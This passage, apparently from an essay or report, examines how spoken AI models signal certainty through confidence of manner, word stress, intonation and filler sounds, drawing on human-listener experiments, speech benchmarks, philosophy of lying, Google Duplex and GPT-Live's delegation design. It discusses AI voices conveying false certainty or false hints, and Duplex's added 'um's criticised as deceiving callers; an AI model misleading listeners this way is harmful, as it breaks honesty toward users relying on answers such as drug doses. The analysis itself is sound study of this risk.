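Bad news lowered the ratings of the man with the confident manner, even though the choices suggest it hardly affected him. On a scale from 1 to 6, he fell from 4.12 to 2.82, which left him almost level with the man who boasted in Experiment 1A, who fell from 4.39 to 2.80. Their cautious rivals differed more. The man who had predicted a poor score stayed at 3.19, presumably because he had been right, while the man who had only looked and sounded timid dropped from 3.07 to 2.45.

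Experiment 1B shows the same pattern, with the two confident women losing about the same number of points. Only Experiment 2 shows a clearly larger penalty for the boast itself, a fall of 0.89 points against 0.41 for the confident manner. So people sometimes penalise a confident manner less than a boast, and they also give less credit for a doubtful manner than for doubt put into words.

### Deniable, or simply attractive?

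Tenney and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. If someone claims to be 95% sure and is wrong, anyone can quote the claim and compare it with the result. A loud voice is less specific. It might mean that the speaker is 60% sure or 95% sure, or it might have nothing to do with the claim, since some people are loud about everything. A defender can also point out that the speaker never said she was sure. Observers find a tone hard to describe to others, and speakers can say they didn't mean to sound that way, because people can't observe their own manner directly.

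Pozzi and Mazzarella (2024), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, explain a similar idea in terms of commitment. They argue that a speaker who expresses confidence invites others to rely on the claim and stakes some reputation on it. Vague signals commit the speaker to less, so they put less of the speaker's reputation at risk.

A rival explanation is that people like a confident manner enough to forgive it when it proves unjustified. If so, it wouldn't matter whether the confidence was deniable. Experiments 3 to 5 were attempts to distinguish between the two explanations.

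Experiment 3 repeated the first experiment with 462 people, but after the poor scores came out, both candidates said that they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how believable each man was from 1 to 6. The man who had shown confidence only in his manner scored 3.63, and the man who had boasted scored 2.33. A general liking for confident people can't easily explain this, because the timid man scored higher than either, at 4.05. The comparison was lopsided, however, because the man who had boasted was contradicting his own printed statement and could hardly have done well. The experiment shows that people can plausibly deny a confident manner, but not that this is why they are punished less for it when they deny nothing.

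Experiment 4 is the cleanest test because everyone saw the same videos. The researchers excluded 35 of the 571 participants from the main analysis, nearly all for misidentifying the more confident man, which left 536. In each video, which lasted about 20 seconds, a man introduced himself and then answered questions on an iPad. One man nodded and moved his finger fluidly, while the other shook his head slowly and hesitated. The researchers told half the participants that the men were doing the emotion-guessing practice round, and told the other half that the men were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had scored below average at guessing emotions.

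The label on the video made a large difference, so the appeal of a confident manner depends on what the confidence seems to be about. Among people who believed they had watched the practice round, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47%. Among people who believed they had watched product ratings, it fell from 77% to 63%. The same nods lost him more support when they appeared to express confidence in answers that turned out to be bad.

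This is good evidence against the view that people forgive a confident manner regardless, but it doesn't show that attractiveness is irrelevant. Nearly two thirds of the product-rating group still preferred the confident man, although he had scored as badly as his rival and, as far as they knew, his manner had nothing to do with the task. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people may take an assertive manner as a sign of general ability. A confident manner could therefore give a speaker an advantage because it is attractive, and deniability could preserve that advantage after bad news.

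### When people did punish a confident voice

Experiment 5 comes closest to a spoken answer. Unlike most of the others, it was not preregistered. In it, 302 students played managers judging two advisers. In clips of about five seconds, each adviser announced two business decisions in plain sentences, such as "We will add Product line A." The confident adviser delivered both in a strong, unwavering voice with matching body language. The cautious adviser was firm about one decision and hesitant about the other. Participants then learned that each adviser had made one good decision and one that failed badly.

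A third of the students watched the clips with sound. Another third also read that the advisers had described themselves as confident or not about each decision. The rest watched without sound, so they could see whether a person seemed confident or hesitant but couldn't match that manner to a particular decision.

| What participants had | Judged the confident adviser better, before the outcomes | Judged him better, after the outcomes | Would believe him about a further decision |
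|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and a written statement of confidence | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Sound only | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| No sound | 73% | 56% | 57% |

With the sound on, the confident adviser lost his lead even though he had never said he was sure. When asked whom they would believe next time, 62% of these students chose the cautious adviser. After the outcomes, they were too evenly split on who was better at the job to show a clear reversal. The evidence is firm that the confident adviser lost his advantage, but only moderately firm that he ended up at a disadvantage.

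The experiment also gave evidence against a simpler explanation of the earlier results, that people saw no overconfidence to punish because they never took the confident manner to be about the task. Students who watched without sound still rated the confident adviser as surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6). They inferred confidence about the task from his manner, even though they couldn't tie that manner to any one claim.

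Removing the sound broke the link between manner and decision, but it also removed the voice and the words. The confident adviser seemed less sure of his decisions in the silent clips than in the others. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the differences between the groups shrank, and the contrast between the silent clips and those with a written statement was no longer clear. They reply that how sure someone seems of a specific decision is itself a measure of how little he can deny. That is reasonable, but it means the adjustment can't settle the matter. The case for the exception therefore rests on Experiments 4 and 5 together, since one changed only what the manner referred to but had men who hardly spoke, while the other had a voice making specific claims but changed several things at once.

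### How much of this is the voice?

Tenney and colleagues count volume and speed of speech as "nonverbal" cues, along with gaze and posture, though they note that "paraverbal" might be a more precise word for the vocal ones. In the first three experiments, participants saw or met the confident candidate, so his voice was only one part of the performance. In Experiment 4, confidence was expressed almost entirely through the head and hands. None of the experiments tested the voice alone, so its share of the effect is unknown. Goupil's listeners, described in the previous section, heard certainty from sound alone, but no one in those studies later learned whether the speaker was right.

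Researchers disagree about whether to group tone of voice with words or with body language. Pozzi and Mazzarella count speech rate, intonation and volume as linguistic cues, along with phrases such as "I'm certain", and treat gestures, facial expressions and posture as vaguer cues that commit the speaker to less. They cite the 2019 experiments in support, although those experiments grouped the voice with the body. Tone is tied more closely to a sentence than posture is, because the voice rises, falls and hesitates on particular words. A confident tone may therefore be harder to deny than spread arms, and the results for "nonverbal" confidence may overstate how easily people forgive it.

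Before the second round of judgments in Experiment 1A, the researchers reminded participants of the candidates. People in the words condition saw the statements again, including the boast, while people in the manner condition saw still photographs, which can show posture but not voice. This weaker reminder may also explain some of the leniency towards the confident manner.

### What users' ratings and complaints would miss

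Companies that run spoken models learn about problems partly from ratings and complaints. We can infer from the experiments on people that this feedback will under-report misleading delivery if listeners rarely hold a tone against a speaker. A user who skipped the leaflet because the voice sounded firm may later report that the dose was wrong. The user is less likely to report that the voice sounded too sure, because that is harder to notice and describe, and a plain transcript attached to the complaint won't show it. Preference ratings for voices are also limited because people give them before learning whether the voice deserved their trust.

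In the invented tablets example, listeners overestimated the model's certainty on all 100 answers. Nobody has a reason to complain about the 60 that were right. The other 40 might produce complaints, but these would be about the facts. A company could receive 40 accurate reports of wrong answers and no reports that the model had sounded too certain.

It would receive even fewer if users never discovered the mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for answers the researchers had assigned. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48%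 of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. The experiment used written conversations and didn't vary how confident the chatbot seemed, but listeners who can't tell that an answer is wrong have no reason to object to its tone.

One objection is that spoken models usually fall under the exception, because they give specific answers that the user can often check. "The dose is two tablets a day" is much more like the adviser's "We will add Product line A" than a candidate's chat about siblings. If the user then reads "three" on the leaflet, the voice has firmly stated a false claim, and Experiment 5 suggests that the user will trust it less. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) found that trust fell more when an assistant did the wrong thing, or nothing, than when it responded late, failed to wake up or woke up by mistake.

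Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, provide stronger support for the objection. Their 200 participants saw an AI's prediction with a numerical confidence score, judged whether the prediction was right, and found out at once. When the AI was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten of 50 rounds they accepted 19%. Li and Steyvers model what the participants learned as

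$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the confidence that the AI reports, $v$ is how likely the participant thinks it is to be right, $b$ is general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly the participant responds to differences in its confidence. After each round, feedback adjusts $b$ and $w$.

If every answer sounds equally sure, a listener can't tell which ones to check, even after long experience with the model. In the equation, $c$ is then a constant, so the listener must give every answer the same $v$. With enough feedback, $v$ can settle at the model's average accuracy. Suppose the model is well calibrated, and its confidence is 0.9 for half its answers and 0.3 for the other half. The listener learns to expect an accuracy of 0.6 for all of them, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

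The exception therefore weakens the argument about feedback most where people check answers often and soon, as when they ask for directions and then follow them. It weakens the argument less for medical or legal questions, where the truth may emerge late or never, and little for impressions that aren't tied to any claim, such as the sense that a warm voice has taken the listener's age into account. Even when users rate a firm voice lower after a wrong answer, the company can't tell from the rating whether they minded the error or the certainty. It could find out by giving the same wrong answer to two groups of test listeners, one in a firm voice and the other in a doubtful one, then revealing the mistake and comparing the ratings.

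People might also excuse a machine more readily than a person because its tone is only a setting, or less readily because somebody chose the setting. The experiments used human actors, so they don't show which. The candidate who stated his doubts kept his rating when those doubts proved justified, while the one who only sounded and looked timid was rated lower. If users treat spoken models the same way, a developer who gives an unsure model a hesitant voice may get little credit for its honesty, and might do better to have it say that it isn't sure.

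## Stress and intonation that imply something false

Stress can change what listeners think a speaker means. "I didn't take YOUR book" suggests that the speaker took somebody else's, while "I didn't take your BOOK" suggests that the speaker took something else. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) measured how well AI models that accept speech can tell such meanings apart.

For this benchmark, people fluent in English wrote sentences whose meaning depends on which words the speaker stresses, and at least one other person checked each sentence. A professional actor recorded every sentence once for each meaning, making 218 recordings of 101 sentences. In the main task, a model receives a recording and chooses between two interpretations. The wording is the same in every recording of a sentence, so a model that ignores the sound can do little better than the 50% expected from guessing.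 In a simpler task, the model also receives the transcript and lists the stressed words.

| Listener or model | Chose the intended meaning |
|---|---|
| People, judging individually | 92.6% |
| Majority vote of three people | 96.0% |
| StresSLM, trained for this task | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6% |
| Five other open models | 49.5% to 56.8% |

Gemini mainly struggled to identify the stressed words. It found about three quarters of them, but only 36% of the words it listed were stressed. When Yosha and colleagues told it which words the actor had stressed, it chose the right meaning 98.1% of the time. They made StresSLM by training an open model, which had scored 53.2%, on about 17,000 examples built from synthetic speech. Since so little training helped so much, these 2025 scores may not hold for current products.

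Other models seem to detect the delivery but not use it. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four audio models on recordings in which only the delivery distinguished a question from a statement, or one emotion from another. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could read the right category from the model's internal activity. But in seven of the eleven, the model used that information less in its answers than when a written note stated the category.

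### Do spoken models stress the right word?

StressTest measures understanding, but a model can mislead through stress only when it speaks. The easiest speaking task is to copy someone else's stress. *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2023) tests this in speech-to-speech models with 3,652 synthetic English recordings, each containing at least one emphasised word. Software checks whether the model emphasises the corresponding word in its output. The F1 score falls when a model misses an emphasis or adds a wrong one. The original recordings scored 89 out of 100 on the same software, which is roughly the ceiling. A model trained with explicit pitch and timing information scored 88. SeamlessM4T, a translation model, scored 18 in English and 14 when translating into Spanish, where the ceiling was 58.

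When a speech translation system stresses the wrong word, the stress may imply something that listeners attribute to the original speaker. In a small test in *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026), six bilingual listeners judged 20 translations from each system. GPT-4o-audio placed the emphasis correctly in 25% of them, and a system built to preserve stress did so in 78%.

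In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the EmphAssess sentences to test whether models can stress a given word on request. GPT-4o-audio had an F1 score of 65, and no other model scored above 31.

*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) uses 113 pairs of contexts to test whether speech synthesisers can infer which word to stress. For example, "The incubator selected Priya as the startup mentor" needs stress on "Priya" if the other person has just said they thought Tom was the mentor, but on "mentor" if they thought Priya would run the investment team. Synthesisers given the context stressed the right word in both versions in at most 3.5% of pairs. Even when the researchers marked the word to stress, the best result was 11.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which only had to name the word in writing, was right about both versions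 in 76.1% of pairs.

The synthesisers' true scores may be higher, because some of the apparent failures may be errors by the software that Turetzky and colleagues used to detect stress. The written test didn't involve this software, which agreed only modestly with human listeners. The listeners also agreed only modestly with one another (0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There is also evidence that a model can learn contrastive stress. *ProsodyLM* (2025) describes a speech model tested on 40 passages in which one character corrects another, as in "No, I said Isabella PUSHED the chair forcefully!" On average, the model raised its pitch on the corrected part and lowered it afterwards, as people do.

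In a chain, the synthesiser has to predict the stress from the text unless the language model marks it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured how accurately models can do this, using three levels of emphasis in audiobooks. The best text-only model predicted the right level for 68.8% of words, compared with 62.0% for giving each word its most common level. A model that also had the recordings reached 84.7%. Two people reading the same passage agreed on only 63.8% of words. This was ordinary emphasis, mostly with no contrast intended, but it means that the text of an answer usually allows several readings, and a synthesiser that produces one of them may imply something nobody intended.

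### "No SERIOUS side effects"

In an invented example, a patient asks a spoken model about a new drug, and it answers, "The trial found no serious side effects." The model's only source is a summary of the trial, according to which the drug caused no side effects of any kind, so the answer is true.

If the voice stresses "serious", as in "no SERIOUS side effects", listeners are more likely to compare it with words that could have replaced it, such as "moderate" and "mild". Without the stress, a listener might still wonder about milder effects, but many won't think about the adjective because "serious side effects" is a set phrase in medicine.

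Let $F(d)$ mean that the trial found side effects of degree $d$. The sentence states only

$$\neg F(\text{serious})$$

With the alternatives in mind, the listener can see that the speaker might have made a stronger claim:

$$\neg F(\text{serious}) \land \neg F(\text{moderate}) \land \neg F(\text{mild})$$

In words, that is "The trial found no side effects", which is shorter as well as more reassuring. The listener assumes that a helpful speaker would have said this if they could, and concludes that the speaker was in no position to say it. If the listener also assumes that the speaker knows the full results, they can go a step further:

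$$F(\text{moderate}) \lor F(\text{mild})$$

They now falsely believe that the drug has milder side effects. They may refuse it, or take it and blame it for an unrelated headache.

Whether the stress misleads depends on what the model knows, and leaving the stress out can mislead too:

| What the summary reports | Even stress | Stress on "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects of any kind | Probably harmless, since the hint is easy to miss | Misleads by suggesting milder effects |
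| No serious side effects, but headaches in a third of patients | May mislead a listener who takes the drug to be free of side effects | Gives a fair hint |
| No serious side effects, with nothing about milder ones | May mislead a listener who takes the drug to be free of side effects | Misleads a listener who thinks the model knows of milder ones |

Developers therefore can't solve the problem by removing stress. If synthesisers rarely adapt their stress to the context, as Turetzky and colleagues found, listeners may more often miss the headaches because the voice is flat than infer nonexistent side effects because a word is stressed. Mentioning the headaches explicitly would be safer than either delivery.

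Stressing other words creates other false hints. "The TRIAL found no serious side effects" suggests that another source did find some, perhaps doctors' reports after the drug went on sale. "The trial FOUND no serious side effects" suggests that it may have missed some.

We don't know how many listeners would draw these inferences. StressTest gave people two interpretations to choose from, whereas a patient on the phone would not be given any. In a matched-transcript test, researchers could play the two versions to separate groups and ask each person how likely it is that the trial found mild side effects.

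### A contour that suggests a reservation

Intonation can imply something without singling out a word. English speakers often let the pitch fall and then rise at the end of a statement when they are holding something back. Saying "The food was good" that way makes the listener expect a "but".

If the model ends its sentence about the trial with this contour, the patient may infer that there is a catch and have to guess what it is. They might guess that the trial was too small, or that the drug is safe but doesn't work. If the model has no information about such a problem, the sentence is true but the suggestion of a catch is false. Conversely, if the summary states that the trial had only 30 patients, a firm final fall may lead the patient to think there is nothing more to know.

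A plain rise is more ambiguous because it can mark a question, doubt about the statement itself, or, in some dialects, neither. An experimenter would therefore have to ask both whether listeners hear a reservation and whether it concerns the trial's result or something the speaker left out.

Researchers know less about how spoken models use these contours than about how they use stress. *Can OpenAI's TTS model convey information status using intonation like humans?* (Hu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's first speech synthesiser could produce pitch contours of various shapes, but did not use them as native speakers of British English do to show which information is new and which is already known. The codes that newer models use for sound are probably not the obstacle, because *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) found that the Mimi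 codes described earlier distinguish rising from falling tunes with very high accuracy. The paper also calls for benchmarks of implicatures that depend on intonation.

### Lying, or only misleading?

Philosophers developed their accounts of lying for people, who have intentions, so suppose the speaker is a salesman for a rival drug. He knows the trial found no side effects at all, but he says "no SERIOUS side effects" to make the patient think there were some.

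On the standard account, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false. In her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Jennifer Saul discusses the usual example of misleading without lying. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie, but most philosophers count the true answer "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" as merely misleading.

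The salesman seems to be in the same position as a doctor who gives the second answer, though this depends on what counts as asserting something. Viebahn (2021) compares several proposals in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*. Saul proposes that context adds to what a speaker says only when the sentence would otherwise be too incomplete to be true or false. "The trial found no serious side effects" is already complete, so on Saul's proposal the milder effects are not part of what the salesman says, and he misleads but doesn't lie.

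On Andreas Stokke's account, what a speaker says also depends on the question being addressed, although the meaning of the words still strictly limits it. Suppose the patient asks, "What side effects does it have?" The salesman's sentence doesn't fully answer this, and the patient fills in the rest from the stress. But the words don't mean that there were mild side effects, whatever the question, so Stokke's account also seems to count the salesman as a misleader. It helps explain how he misleads the patient. Stress on "serious" fits an answer to a different question, namely what kind of side effects the trial ruled out, and he can answer that question truthfully while appearing to answer the patient's.

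Viebahn proposes that liars take on a commitment that misleaders avoid. A speaker is committed to a claim if they are responsible for defending the idea that they *know* it. The test is whether they can dismiss a challenge without contradicting themselves. If the patient asks, "How do you know there were mild side effects?", the salesman can reply that he never claimed there were any. He can't give that reply if the patient asks how he knows there were no serious ones, but that claim is true, so he hasn't lied.

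Stokke's and Viebahn's accounts of lying differ on sarcasm. In one of Viebahn's examples, Greta has studied hard for an exam but wants to look cool. Asked whether she studied, she rolls her eyes and says, "Of course I have studied for the exam." Her words are true, so on Stokke's account she doesn't lie. Viebahn thinks she does, because her manner makes it so clear she means she didn't study that she couldn't consistently deny meaning it, though a reviewer of his paper was less sure. On Viebahn's view, a salesman who calls a careful trial "VERY thorough" in an unmistakably sarcastic voice is lying, even though a transcript would show only a true statement.

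Viebahn also thinks that intonation can weaken a claim. "The capital of Paraguay is Asunción" is usually an assertion when the speaker says it without hesitation and with a falling pitch. With hesitation and a rising pitch, it is closer to a guess, and the speaker only has to defend a weaker claim, such as that they believe it. In the tablets example, a person who is 60% sure of the dose but states it firmly takes on a responsibility to show that they know it, and they can't do that. This is a fault but not a lie about the dose, because they don't believe the dose is wrong.

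Jörg Meibauer defines lying more broadly. In *Lying at the Semantics-Pragmatics Interface* (2014), according to Viebahn, he counts even the doctor's careful answer as a lie. He would presumably also count the salesman's use of stress, since both speakers use a true sentence to convey something they believe is false.

### Dishonesty without a lie

Barber argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to the line between lying and misleading. He starts from a dispute between Saul and Seana Shiffrin. Saul holds that lying is usually no worse than deceiving someone with words in another way, because the motive and outcome are the same and the difference in method is trivial. Shiffrin holds that lying does a separate kind of wrong, because moral life depends on people being able to rely on what others tell them. Barber accepts that abusing communication is wrong in itself, but argues that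 a false hint abuses it as much as a lie does.

He therefore proposes a category of communicative dishonesty, which is expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or hinting at it. An act is expressive, in his sense, if performing it requires intending others to recognise it as that kind of act. Hinting is expressive because nobody can drop a hint without meaning it to be recognised as a hint. Someone who scatters a neighbour's rubbish across the lawn so that the neighbour will suspect foxes deceives the neighbour but expresses nothing.

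The salesman is dishonest in Barber's sense because he wants the patient to notice the stressed word and take the hint. He would be equally dishonest if he used a pitch that falls and then rises to suggest a reservation he doesn't have. Putting on a firm voice to hide doubt seems more like scattering the rubbish, because the speaker wants the listener to mistake the voice for a natural sign of certainty. False stress is therefore closer to lying than false confidence is.

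If a synthesiser stresses "serious" because it predicted the stress wrongly, nobody meant to imply anything, so Barber's definition doesn't apply. Only a definition based on the effect on the listener covers such accidents.

### Can a tone of voice bind a speaker?

One objection to blaming speakers for such hints is that intonation is too vague. The salesman could add, "In fact, it found none at all", without contradicting himself. He could also claim later that he stressed the word by chance. Listeners may not agree that he stressed it. When de Seyssel and colleagues asked expert annotators to mark the emphasised words in some of their English recordings, the annotators found only half of them, though 86% of the words they marked had been emphasised. It seems unfair to hold a speaker to an implication that half the audience would miss.

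But those annotators heard synthetic sentences with no context. In StressTest, people who heard clear recordings and chose between two possible meanings picked the intended one more than 90% of the time. People also largely agree on where stress belongs. When Turetzky and colleagues gave three readers a written context and asked which word should be stressed, any two of them agreed 79% of the time on average. Stress can apparently convey a particular message, at least when the speaker does it well and the listener has the context.

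Deniability doesn't excuse the salesman either. Barber compares two shoplifters. One disables the security tag, so the evidence is in her bag if anyone stops her. The other drops things carelessly into his bag and claims it was a mistake. The second shoplifter is harder to convict, but he has done the same wrong.

Another, more direct reply is that some intonation has a conventional meaning, much as words do. A rising or falling pitch can be all that distinguishes a question from a statement. The contour that signals a reservation may convey by convention that the speaker is holding something back, but not what. If the patient asked, "What's the catch?", the speaker could hardly claim to be puzzled, though he could still deny having meant any particular catch.

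Stress can decide whether a sentence with "only" is true. Suppose a trial gave a high dose of a drug to both adults and children, and the adults received no other dose. "The trial only gave the HIGH dose to adults" is true, because it means adults got no other dose. "The trial only gave the high dose to ADULTS" is false, because it means children didn't get the high dose. Linguists call such constructions focus-sensitive. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) includes 52 pairs of test items to study whether text models can handle "only" when capital letters or other marks show the stress.

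A speaker who knows the facts about the doses and stresses "adults" has said something false, not just hinted at it, and on any of these accounts he has lied. If a spoken model stresses the wrong word in such a sentence, a parent may wrongly conclude that no child in the trial received the high dose. Someone who checked only the transcript couldn't tell whether the spoken answer was true.

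## Hesitation without doubt in Google Duplex and ChatGPT's GPT-Live

Smith and Clark (1993) found in *On the Course of Answering Questions* that people who felt less sure of an answer took longer to give it and said "um" or "uh" more often. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) found that listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer if it came after a delay or an "um" or "uh".

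A machine can produce the same delays and sounds for reasons unrelated to doubt. Google's engineers built them into Duplex, a system that phoned businesses for customers. They also occur in GPT-Live, the full-duplex system that has run ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026.

### Why Google Duplex said "um"

At a conference in May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of the company's Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered didn't seem to realise that they were talking to a machine. The system only made bookings and asked about opening hours.

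Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias explained the sounds in a blog post that month. Part of the synthesiser joined units of recorded sound, and it could add an "uh" where two units differed widely. The system also added hesitations during deliberate waits to signal that it was still processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts. In Google's user studies, conversations with these sounds seemed more familiar and natural.

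According to the post, Duplex also sometimes hesitated when it had to reply quickly. People who say something simple, such as "hello?", expect an immediate reply, so Duplex used faster, lower-confidence models to interpret their speech. In extreme cases it used a quicker approximation instead of waiting for its core neural network. The engineers usually made these replies more hesitant, because a person who hadn't fully understood would hesitate too. After a complicated sentence, they sometimes made Duplex wait longer than it needed to, because this felt more natural.

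A receptionist who heard Duplex hesitate therefore could not tell whether the hesitation came from real doubt about what she had just said, a computation still running, an awkward join between two sounds, or a delay added for effect.

Critics objected mainly to the imitation of a human being. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote on Twitter that Google had added the "ummm" to deceive the person on the other end, and called it horrifying. Within days, Google promised to build disclosure into Duplex. When the company demonstrated the system to journalists that June, Duplex introduced itself as an automated service and said it was recording the call.

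A caller that announces it is a machine corrects the belief that it is human, but doesn't explain what its "um" means. It can still say "um" to cover a join between two sounds, and the receptionist can still conclude that it is unsure about the appointment time.

### How much an "uh" matters in a synthetic voice

*Where's the uh, hesitation?* (Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, 2022) used a synthetic voice to measure how much doubt listeners hear in such sounds. The researchers trained it on 25 unscripted monologues by one male speaker of Irish English, each about ten minutes long, because hesitations in read or acted speech often sound forced. They could place an "uh" anywhere in a sentence and set the average pitch and speed. The synthesiser based the remaining details on how the man had talked, which avoided the artificial sound of an altered recording.

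The researchers wrote eight sentences, all starting with "I think", such as "I think that's the more accurate version." Each sentence had a version with no "uh", one that began with "uh", and one with "uh" in the middle ("the more uh, accurate version"). They recorded each version in every combination of three pitches and three speeds, for 216 recordings in all. The analysis covers 34 online listeners, who rated every recording on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident". The software stored their answers as numbers from 0 to 100.

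| Feature | Settings | Sounded most confident | F value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | None, at the start, in the middle | None | 598 |
| Average pitch | 107, 122 or 147 hertz | Low | 99 |
| Speed | 3.2, 3.6 or 3.8 syllables a second | Fast | 52 |

An F value compares the variation in ratings associated with a feature to the remaining variation, and would be close to 1 if the feature made no difference. All three features had clear effects, which mostly added together. Fast, low-pitched speech without an "uh" sounded the most confident, and slow, high-pitched speech with an "uh" in the middle sounded the least confident. An "uh" in the middle, like the "um" after "leaflet" in the tablets example, lowered the ratings more than one at the start.

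The features also interacted. The difference between low and medium pitch was reliable only without an "uh", and in low-pitched sentences, speed mattered more without one. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that a filled pause is so noticeable that it hides finer differences. They recommend that developers use filled pauses for large changes in how uncertain a voice sounds, and pitch and speed for small ones. Developers could use this advice to make a voice match the system's real confidence or only to make it seem human.

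The result for average pitch does not necessarily contradict Goupil and colleagues, whose listeners ignored average pitch. The low and high settings here were about five and a half semitones apart, while the changes in Goupil's recordings were typically about one semitone. Kirkland and colleagues also let the synthesiser choose the melody of each sentence, and some sentences rose at the end. They point out that these rises may partly account for the high average, so listeners may have been responding to the rises.

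It is less clear that listeners heard doubt about the facts. One end of the scale was labelled "very hesitant", and a person can call a voice with an "uh" hesitant without concluding that the speaker might be wrong. Every sentence also began with "I think", which is itself a hedge. Each listener heard the same eight sentences 27 times, which makes small differences in delivery more noticeable than they would be in a single phone call. The experiment is good evidence that a synthetic "uh" affects how confident a voice sounds, but only weak evidence about how much it would change anyone's reliance on an answer.

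Kirkland and colleagues chose the synthesiser's hesitations, as any developer could. The sentences it spoke firmly were no better supported than those it spoke with an "uh".

### Talking while another model works

In GPT-Live, unlike Kirkland's voice, the model that speaks may not be the one that finds the answer. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model hands it to another model, a step OpenAI calls delegation, and can keep talking in the meantime. At launch the other model was GPT‑5.5. Since September, the voice feature has also been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

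OpenAI's delegation guide for outside developers describes the exchange in more detail, although ChatGPT may connect the models differently. Suppose a pharmacy uses GPT-Live on its phone line and runs the second model, the backend, itself. A customer asks how many tablets to take.

1. The voice model requests help from the backend.
2. The system prompts the voice model to acknowledge the request aloud, perhaps with "Let me check." The pharmacy's software can cancel this acknowledgement, and the developer can set a delay, 800 milliseconds in OpenAI's example, to leave time for doing so.
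3. The backend looks up the leaflet. The voice model can carry on listening and talking.
4. The pharmacy's software returns the result as plain text, with a limit of 500 tokens (a few hundred words) for each message. It labels the text either as something to say aloud or as background.
5. The voice model speaks the result. OpenAI trained it to paraphrase such text instead of reading it out, so it chooses the final wording as well as the tone.

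The backend supplies the dose, then, and the voice model determines how sure the dose sounds.

To shorten the wait in the third step, OpenAI's engineers prepare the second model when the call begins, before anyone has asked a question, so that it has already processed the start of the conversation. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can "briefly keep the exchange moving" while the other model works but can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. Some of what the user hears during the wait is therefore meant to fill it.

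*The Batch*, a newsletter about AI, argues that separating conversation from reasoning lets GPT-Live benefit from every improvement in OpenAI's best models and reply quickly without giving up careful reasoning. The separation helps the quality of answers, but it also makes it harder for the voice to reflect how good a particular answer is.

### What a pause can mean

When the pharmacy's customer hears a pause before "two tablets", it can have several causes:

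| Cause of the pause | What it reveals about the answer |
|---|---|
| The backend is still searching or reasoning | That work is under way, though not how sure the result will be |
| Sound data arrives late, or the voice model runs slowly | Nothing |
| The voice model is leaving room for the customer to speak | Nothing |
| The developer asked for a thoughtful manner | Nothing |
| The voice model is unsure what to say | Something, if its uncertainty affects its timing |

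Uberti and Malkani note that a delay in transmission, processing or the model's computation can cause an audible pause. When data arrives late, the software transmitting the audio may also slow the speech slightly to avoid a gap, then speed it up to catch up. Kirkland's listeners heard slower speech as less confident, so a weak phone signal could in principle make an answer sound more doubtful. Uberti and Malkani describe the slowing as subtle, though, so it may not have this effect.

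Pauses that give the user time to respond are often helpful. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-teaching company, found that GPT‑Live‑1 gave learners more time to think and interrupted them almost 80% less often than earlier turn-taking systems. A learner would be wrong to take that silence as a sign that the tutor is unsure about the lesson.

OpenAI's published accounts don't establish whether doubt ever makes GPT-Live pause. It may have learned some version of this habit from recordings of people.

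A delay could even lead listeners to doubt the more reliable answers. People usually answer more slowly when they are less certain, but GPT-Live may be slow because it has looked something up or passed the question to a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which describes the product's safety testing, reports that the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence.

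In an invented example, GPT-Live answers 50 questions immediately from memory and gets 35 right. It delegates another 50, pausing each time, and gets 45 right. A listener who trusts quick answers more than slow ones will put more trust in the answers that are 70% accurate than in those that are 90% accurate. In practice, the quick answers might be more accurate, because the questions that the voice model delegates are also harder. Either way, a habit that people learned from talking to one another may not work with GPT-Live, and users can't easily learn a new rule when the model behind the voice changes from one month to the next.

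### What the voice would need from the other model

For GPT-Live's tone to express real uncertainty about a delegated answer, information about that uncertainty has to reach the voice model. Let $c$ be the backend's confidence, $m$ the message it returns, $x$ everything else available to the voice model (the conversation so far, its instructions on style, the time the message took to arrive), and $d$ the delivery. If the message is the only link between the models, then

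$$P(d \mid c, m, x) = P(d \mid m, x)$$

The backend's confidence can affect how the answer sounds only through the message it returns and the rest of the conversation. If the backend returns "The dose is two tablets a day" when it is 95% sure, and returns the same sentence when it is 60% sure, the voice model has no basis for speaking the two differently. The voice model might still hesitate because it finds the question hard, but that would express its own doubt, not the backend's.

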